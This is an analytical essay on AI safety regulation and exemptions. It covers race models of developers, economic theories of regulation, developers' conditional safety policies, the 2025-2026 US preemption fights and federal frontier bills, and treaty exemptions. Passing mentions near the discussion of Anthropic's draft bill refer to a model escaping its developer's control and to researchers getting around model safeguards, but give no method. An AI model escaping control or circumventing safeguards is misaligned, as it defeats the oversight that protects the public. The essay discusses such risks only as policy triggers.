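The example also assumes a larger slowdown than most safety duties cause. Suppose a rule adds a month of testing to eleven months of work, and the developer can do nothing else in that month. The sole exempt developer would then gain $1.7 million, and the last to become exempt would gain $1.6 million. These are small shares of a $100 million prize, but if the prize were $10 billion, a month's lead would be worth about $167 million.

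*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing race models for assuming a single winner, when open and proprietary models can coexist and serve different customers, and for ignoring users' trust. An exempt developer might lose customers who want a tested product. If distrust cut the value of its prize by 20%, it would still expect $32 million, compared with $25 million without the exemption. The exemption would stop being worthwhile only if distrust cut the prize's value by more than 37.5%.

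### When rivals fight an exemption

In this race, whatever one developer gains, the others lose. When officials exempt one developer, the other three each drop from $25 million to $20 million. Together they lose $15 million, so as a group they have as much reason to stop the exemption as the applicant has to seek it. But if opposing it costs $6 million, no single rival will pay, because each stands to lose only $5 million.

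With ten developers, the applicant would gain $8.2 million and each rival would lose only $0.9 million. With two, the single rival would lose as much as the applicant gained. Rivals should therefore oppose an exemption most strongly where there are few developers, as there are at the frontier of AI.

A rival can also respond by asking for an exemption of its own. Once officials have exempted one developer, reversing that decision would be worth $5 million to each bound rival, while getting its own exemption would be worth $13.3 million. If both campaigns cost the same, a rival does better by seeking a reversal only if that is at least about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. In 2025, owners of coal plants responded to the first exemptions from the mercury rule by requesting their own.

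Opposition worked better against tariff suspensions, which a single objection in Congress could block. Rivals are most likely to defeat an exemption when they hear of the request in time, one objection carries weight, and officials are unlikely to grant every request. The federal framework for testing AI models does not meet the first condition, because companies don't know about the decisions they might oppose.

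### An identical rule with unequal effects

Extending the exemption to every developer removed the competitive gain in the example because the rule slowed them all by the same amount. Suppose instead that all four would move at speed 1 without the rule, and the rule slows developer A by 10% but the others by half, perhaps because A already runs most of the required tests. The rule then raises A's chance of winning from 25% to 37.5%, even though all four have the same legal duties. Relief for all four would cost A $12.5 million and be worth about $4.2 million to each of the others. The others would have a competitive reason to lobby for relief even if it had to go to everyone, while A would defend the rule.

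The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this kind of advantage in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showing that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price. Roughly, the firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does.

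Suppose a safety duty costs every firm $10 million a year. A large firm that sells 100 million units pays 10 cents a unit, while a small firm that sells 5 million pays $2. If the market price rises by 50 cents and sales stay the same, the large firm gains $40 million a year and the small one loses $7.5 million. The large firm therefore does not need an exemption and has good reason to oppose one for small firms.

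This theory supports the suspicion that leading AI companies favour regulation because it keeps out competitors, but there is little evidence of this in AI. Few of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the idea, and the state laws already exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Among the largest companies, a difference of a few million dollars in compliance costs is unlikely to matter much, but a duty that delayed one company's models by months and another's by days would matter far more.

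### Exempting a developer and binding its customers

A developer can also profit from an exemption when the rule binds its customers instead of its rivals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level before selling the product. If either company declines to take part, neither earns anything.

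In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and earns a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing for safety, the specialist has to make the whole improvement. This costs about 0.240, and its share of revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit by complying. The developer knows this and stops spending on safety. Its profit rises by 31%, to 0.245, while the finished product is slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule.

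An even weaker rule can reduce safety further. With an equal split, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, so a requirement of 0.38 would cut it from 0.5 to 0.38. A requirement of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, because it is at least as high as the level the companies would have chosen anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement will backfire however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share. They also consider what happens when the companies can renegotiate the split after learning the rule. In their example with a minimum of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

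A rule that binds both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because the specialist acts last. Once the developer had built the model to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer a profit of only 0.125. The rule serves as a binding contract between them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

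The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it does not include a race between rivals. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If most of the harm fell on other people, the companies would probably choose less safety to begin with, and a weak rule would have less room to lower it. Laufer and colleagues still found the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance. Their result is relevant to proposals to move duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. A developer could gain from such a change even if none of its competitors had to do more.

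### Models of an unsafe race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have studied races between developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who need a certain number of rounds of work to reach a prize. A safe developer pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, but a disaster may wipe out its earnings.

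Suppose an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 50% chance of disaster. Let the prize be worth 100 over the time a safe developer needs to win it, and ignore the smaller sums the developers earn and spend before then. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins in two-thirds of the time. Payoffs in the model are rates of earning, so the faster win would be worth 150 without the risk of disaster and is worth 75 with it, while the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 37.5 each. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

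Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 such developers and let them copy whoever earned more, a method known as evolutionary game theory. Let s be the unsafe speed and p the chance of disaster. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. Unsafe conduct tends to spread if it earns more than safe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which happens when (1 − p)(s + s/2) > 1/2, or p < 1 − 1/(3s).

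At a speed of 1.5, both conditions hold when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. In this range, developers choose to be unsafe although they would all be better off safe, so a rule can help them. Above 78%, they choose to be safe without a rule because of the danger to themselves. Below 33%, the model implies that they should take the risk, because the benefit of finishing sooner outweighs the harm from occasional disasters.

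That last conclusion depends on who suffers the disaster. Han and colleagues report that the results do not change if the other developers share the loss, but they measure welfare by developers' average earnings. A disaster that also harmed the public could justify a safety rule at a much lower risk than 33%.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add developers who behave safely and punish rivals who don't. They might report an unsafe rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. This slows both the rival and the punisher in later rounds. If it slows them equally, and enough to stop the unsafe rival completely, punishers prevail wherever developers as a group are better off safe. They prevail even though punishing stops them too, because they still do well against one another and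 an unsafe developer never wins the prize from a punisher.

This condition is hard to meet, since few complaints to a regulator will stop a competitor's work altogether. The model also assumes that punishers act only against unsafe rivals, but a real company might accuse a careful rival just to slow it down.

### Sanctions for everyone or only for broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found that punishment that is effective and takes little from the punisher also suppresses unsafe development at low levels of risk, where developers as a group would gain from moving faster. A regulator could in principle punish unsafe conduct only where the risk is high enough, but there is usually little data for estimating the risk of a technology in its early stages, as Han (2022) points out in *Understanding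 Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let each pair of developers decide whether to sign a safety agreement. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. Otherwise, both can be unsafe without punishment. If a developer signs and then breaks the agreement, its partner or an outside institution punishes it.

The earlier numbers help explain why this works. When the chance of disaster is 50%, two developers who sign and keep their word get 50 each. If one refuses, the other will usually stop being careful too, and both get 37.5, so the one who refused ends up worse off. When the chance of disaster is 10%, two unsafe developers get 67.5 each, so both do better without an agreement. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, provided the developers know it or learn from each other's results. The punishment still has to be strong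 enough. Han and colleagues found that when it was inefficient, some developers signed the agreement and then cheated, while others kept their own promises but left it to others to punish cheats.

The agreement resembles extending relief equally, because a developer that frees itself from the safety duty also frees its rival and so gains no lead. But developers would choose to stay unregulated whenever that suited both of them, even if a disaster would mainly hurt other people. A government that cares about public harm can't leave the choice to them.

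A rule may not need to cover every developer if some of them influence many others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe conduct was less common than in a population where everyone competes with everyone, at almost every level of speed and risk. Unsafe conduct hardly differed from that population on a grid where every developer had the same number of neighbours. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by acting on a well-chosen minority.

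This is an argument for exempting most developers, much as size thresholds do. It seems more relevant to the thousands of companies that build AI products than to the few frontier developers. Frontier developers all compete with one another, so the population in which everyone meets everyone is probably a better comparison for them, and a rule is still needed in that population.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

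Some developers have made their own safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

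Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Both policies suggest that developers worry about being the only one bound. In the four-developer race, a company's expected prize falls from $25 million to $14.3 million if it keeps its safeguards while its three rivals drop theirs. Another possible reason for such clauses is that one company's safeguards may prevent little additional harm once a competitor has released a dangerous model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk fits this explanation well. Anthropic's condition depends on how close its competitors are, even if they have done nothing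 unsafe, which points more clearly to concern about losing the race.

These clauses are weaker than the agreements in the model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, where both developers know whether an agreement exists and cheating is punished. Under these clauses, each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. If one company wrongly concluded that a competitor had dropped a safeguard and then relaxed its own, it would give other companies a reason to do the same.

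A developer that copies a rival's unsafe behavior may also act too late to deter it. In the 2019 model, Han and colleagues included developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Including them did not make safety more common in short races for a large prize, presumably because an unsafe rival that gains even one round can finish first. It did make safety more common in much longer races, where earnings along the way mattered more than the final prize.

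California's SB 53 could give such clauses legal effect because it requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A company whose framework included a clause about competitors would in effect have written its own exemption, and would be the first to judge when the exemption applied.

### The calls for common limits in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for limits that would also apply to their competitors. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed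 to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, endorsed Amodei's essay.

Anthropic acted alone on a step that probably slows it only a little, and asked for coordination on a step that could slow it a lot. The race example predicts this. If all four developers are moving at speed 2 and one slows to speed 1, its expected prize falls by $10.7 million. If all four slow down together, none of them loses anything to the others. A common limit could therefore let each company do something it wants to do but cannot safely do alone, as the rule that binds both companies does in Laufer and colleagues' model.

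The calls also fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, since a company in the lead may like a limit that stops others from catching up. Public statements can't show which motive matters more, and the companies' positions on detailed rules would be better evidence. A company that only wants to avoid slowing down alone should accept a limit that burdens it as much as its rivals, while one that wants an advantage will prefer limits it already meets.

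On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company may sincerely believe that its own precautions are enough, but it would also profit from staying out of a voluntary agreement. If three of the four developers slowed down and the fourth did not, the fourth would have an expected prize of $40 million and the others $20 million each, the same as if officials had exempted it from a law. Governments have the same incentive when they negotiate limits with one another.

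## Exemptions in the proposals for one national AI standard in the United States

In the United States, technology companies usually want any limits on AI to be national, so that they don't have to follow a different law in each state. Congress could arrange this by preempting state laws, but preemption can itself relieve companies of duties. If Congress overrode a state's safety law without replacing it, every developer under that law would be free of its duties. Unlike the exemptions described so far, an exception to preemption therefore keeps a duty in force.

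Preemption relieves every developer of state rules at once, so each company has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Trade associations get around this by sharing the cost among their members. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a campaign by one such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions, so the estimate is little help in working out what state laws cost companies.

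### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred all states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and systems. The ban would have benefited every developer. It made exceptions for state laws that made AI easier to deploy and for generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology. Without the second exception, a state might have struggled to prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot. The bill contained no federal safety duties to replace the state ones. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports that Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and wanted a national transparency standard instead.

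Republican leaders needed almost every vote in their party. The House had passed the bill by a single vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's version, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would oppose it if the ban stayed. In the Senate, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could lose only three votes. They were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving part of a new $500 million broadband fund, so a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the money.

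Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted further concessions. Her state, the home of the country-music industry, had passed a law in 2024 protecting performers from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long sponsored a federal bill on children's online safety. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on both subjects, along with general consumer-protection law. Her vote depended on the exceptions for children and for people's likenesses. The exception for generally applicable law was older and reassured many members. The shorter term addressed the objection, shared by Amodei, that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology.

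The compromise protected these state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. If Tennessee had enforced its voice law against an AI company, the company could have argued in court that the burden was too great. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and, with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed deleting the whole ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted for deletion once they had clearly lost.

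The exceptions went to groups that were already organised, such as musicians and child-safety campaigners, which fits Olson's argument. No group won an exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. California had not yet passed SB 53, so few people had such a law to defend.

### Pressure on the states without a new law

Congressional leaders left a second version of the ban out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. The administration thus included some of the summer's exceptions in its proposal from the start.

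In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that neither the president nor the commission has this power. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but states may give way before a court decides. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

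Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a law with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader opposing it, and it died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, but Utah's developers remained free of the bill's duties without any change in federal law.

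### The 2026 proposals

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The duties and the preemption of state law would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

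Other members quickly objected. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year freeze on state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

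In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers its own draft, the AEGIS Act. Cruz's SANDBOX Act and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September take other approaches.

| Proposal | Who has duties | Who is exempt | Government and military use | Waivers | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller developers, from the main duties | Unclear from summaries | Unclear from summaries | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years |
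| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Developers of smaller models; the lowest tier has no audits | Risks from lawful federal activity don't count | None, but officials can raise the thresholds | Frontier-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| AEGIS Act, private draft | The largest developers | Smaller developers | Not public | Not public | Some on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
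| SANDBOX Act | Nobody new | Companies that win a waiver | No new rule | A White House office, case by case | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Everyone else | No binding rule | None needed | None |

Much less is publicly known about another bill, the American AI Security Act. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, says that it was introduced on 18 September and that its requirements are mandatory, unlike those of the federal testing framework.

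### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, one that had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

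These thresholds would change who is exempt. A start-up that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years is far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but it would count as large under the federal bill. An established company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years must publish a safety framework in California if it has trained a frontier model. The federal bill would in effect exempt that company by overriding California's requirement and putting the company in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit.

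A laboratory that sold nothing could spend $20 billion on frontier models and still have only the lightest duties, because the higher tiers apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Few investors would fund this for long, although some might if the laboratory hoped to build a much more capable system before selling anything.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but they could not lower them. They must choose levels that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. If improved methods made dangerous models possible with 10^25 operations, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which reached frontier performance with a fraction of the usual computation, suggest that this could happen. The bill has no case-by-case waivers, so a company seeking an exemption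 would have to lobby for a higher threshold, which would exempt every developer below it.

The bill's exemption for government use is narrower than the EU AI Act's. The bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in a cyberattack, the developer would not have to count that use among the model's risks, but would still have to assess what criminals could do with the same model. A developer could also delay its public report on a confidential national-security release if it sent the report to the Commerce Department first. The public would have less information but a regulator would still be informed, which is one answer to the argument that secrecy requires a complete exclusion.

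### Preemption that reaches further than the duties

A federal law can override state duties even for companies it doesn't regulate. Trahan's office said the June draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That law applies to small developers as well as large ones. A small company would therefore lose a state duty and take on little federal regulation in its place, while a company with $500 million in revenue would have to be audited every six months.

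The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as its main targets. States could still regulate people who use AI, enforce generally applicable laws, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But the text on incident reporting refers to incidents involving any "AI model", not only frontier models, so a state apparently could not require a developer below the threshold of 10^26 operations to report a stolen model. The federal bill would not require it either.

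The July text would also create a gap between the state and federal duties. A large developer would have up to a year after the law passed to publish its framework, but the preemption clause has no such delay. California's duty to publish a framework could therefore lapse as much as a year before the federal duty began. Outside assessment of the largest developers would start later still. A developer that was already complying would probably keep its framework, but one that wanted to weaken it during the gap could do so without breaking either law.

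One reason for the bill to preempt state law is that a company that has to file incident reports in several states, with different definitions and deadlines, spends money on paperwork that may not make anyone safer. National rules are also a natural response to risks that cross state lines. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks of this kind. These arguments support replacing state duties with federal ones, but they don't support removing a state duty from a company that gets no federal duty in its place.

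### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

Anthropic's draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish their findings and have independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department review them. A company spokesperson said the draft would let the government block dangerous uses of the most powerful models, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covered developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A developer of such models with no revenue would therefore still be covered if it spent enough on research.

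The government could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension.

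Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than other frontier laboratories, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model directly. A first order could last 45 days, and a later one could last 90 days and be renewed. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, notify Congress and, if the developer requested a hearing, show adequate evidence.

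A month before Politico's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set mandatory safety standards, so they are bound to be suspicious of a company that drafts its own law. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its draft would override parts of California's law, which is consistent with that position only if the draft counts as strong.

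Anthropic has an interest in limiting federal power, because the June export controls forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mills reports that the Commerce Department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would apparently have had to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent.

Whether this limit is an exemption depends on whom AI developers are compared with. It would protect all covered developers equally, so none would gain an advantage over a direct rival. It would also prevent officials from singling out one developer, which an ordinary safety law would allow. But AI developers would have a protection that companies in other industries lack. A chip maker, for example, can lose export permission without a hearing before a judge. In that sense the draft exempts the whole frontier industry,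 though from a government power rather than a safety duty.

The FRONTIER Act contains a similar limit. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. The limit doesn't apply to other grounds, so an official could still use export controls to address a lesser security concern but, perversely, would have to follow the procedure if they believed a disaster was imminent. Developers facing export controls would then have reason to argue that the official's real concern was catastrophic risk.

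Putting one department in charge prevents conflicting orders, but nobody else can act if that department is slow or too close to the industry. Baker Botts points out that no known AI incident has yet caused damage on the scale the draft requires. The power could still have been useful, because the test concerns future risk and a minor incident can reveal a serious danger. However, the test would not cover a model likely to cause $900 million of damage.

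### Waivers for applicants and promises from signatories

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that obstructs an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

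Regulators could learn from such trials whether an old rule is still necessary. A rule that requires a human signature at every step, for instance, may make little sense for software that works safely without one. The bill would also have the office recommend permanent rule changes to Congress, which could eventually extend the relief to everyone. Until then, a company with a waiver would compete against rivals that still had to follow the rule. An exemption was worth most under those conditions in the race between four developers. A company refused by the agency could also try again with political appointees. The same combination of discretion and access invited favouritism in the tariff programme.

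The White House accord has no waivers because nobody has to join. According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models but are not among the six. A company that stays out has no commitments, and a signatory that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers instead. The accord may still be useful if the signatories' auditors publish enough for customers to compare the companies, since companies that hadn't signed would then have to explain why they had no audit.

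### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by early December. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but not the full text.

Senators had discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced their own bill,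 the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two simpler proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Such a ban comes closer to treating all developers alike than a law with revenue tiers does. But as announced, it applies to companies, so it is unclear whether a government laboratory could still build superintelligence.

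Any bill that has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau and colleagues report. Trump can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

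### The same law in every state

Trahan's revised version would change the FRONTIER Act's preemption from a ceiling to a floor. A federal ceiling replaces state duties on the same subject, even stricter ones, while a floor leaves stricter state laws in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the Senate for a floor in September.

A federal exemption is more valuable under a ceiling than under a floor, because a floor would still leave the exempt developer having to obey the strictest state's law. Suppose three states have strict safety laws, and a developer has a 20% chance of winning an exemption from each. If the developer follows one safety framework for the whole country, it saves little unless all three states exempt it. The chance of that is 0.8% if their decisions are independent. If one federal law replaces all three and the developer is just as likely to win an exemption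 from it, the chance is 20%. The real difference is probably smaller because states influence one another. New York, for example, adopted California's revenue threshold.

A federal floor would let the law differ from state to state. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants a consistent standard across all 50 states and says conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, so the federal bill's 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter. But if a state required a much more detailed report within 15 days, the answer would depend on whether speed or detail mattered more.

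Neither version would give all developers the same duties, and the bill's supporters don't claim otherwise. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for recognising that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Franklin wants to spare start-ups from federal paperwork, while Schruers wants companies to have one nationwide standard to follow, and a single law could do both. Under the July text, a developer's federal duties would depend on the tier its models, revenue and spending put it in, so developers in Texas and California would have the same duties if they were in the same tier, while two in San Francisco could have very different ones.

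## Exemptions in agreements between states

Congress can override California's AI law without California's consent, but nobody has that power over the United States or China. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a country that has not consented to it. A government that dislikes a proposed rule can refuse to join, so negotiators often offer it an exemption to persuade it to join.

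Suppose ten countries each carry out 100 dangerous experiments a year. A strict treaty would make each member give up 80 of them, but only three countries would join, so the world total would fall by 240. A looser treaty that exempts military experiments would make each member give up only 40, but nine countries would join, so the total would fall by 360. The strict treaty would need at least five members to reduce the total by more than that.

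The looser treaty could easily lose this advantage. If each member relabelled a third of those 40 experiments as military and continued them, the total would fall by only 240, the same as under the strict treaty. The comparison also treats all experiments as equally harmful. If the military ones are much more likely to cause a disaster, a treaty that exempts them may prevent few disasters, however many countries sign it.

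### Five permanent exemptions for nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempts nuclear-weapon states from two duties that it places on every other member. Article II forbids the other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

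The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for five nuclear-armed countries has no end date, unlike an exemption for an existing boiler, which ends when the boiler wears out. The treaty first ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. All five countries still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more.

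The exemption for five nuclear-armed states probably made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. Even with it, France and China did not join until 1992, and it is hard to imagine any of the five joining a treaty that required them to disarm first. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, since American security guarantees also discouraged some countries from building them. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

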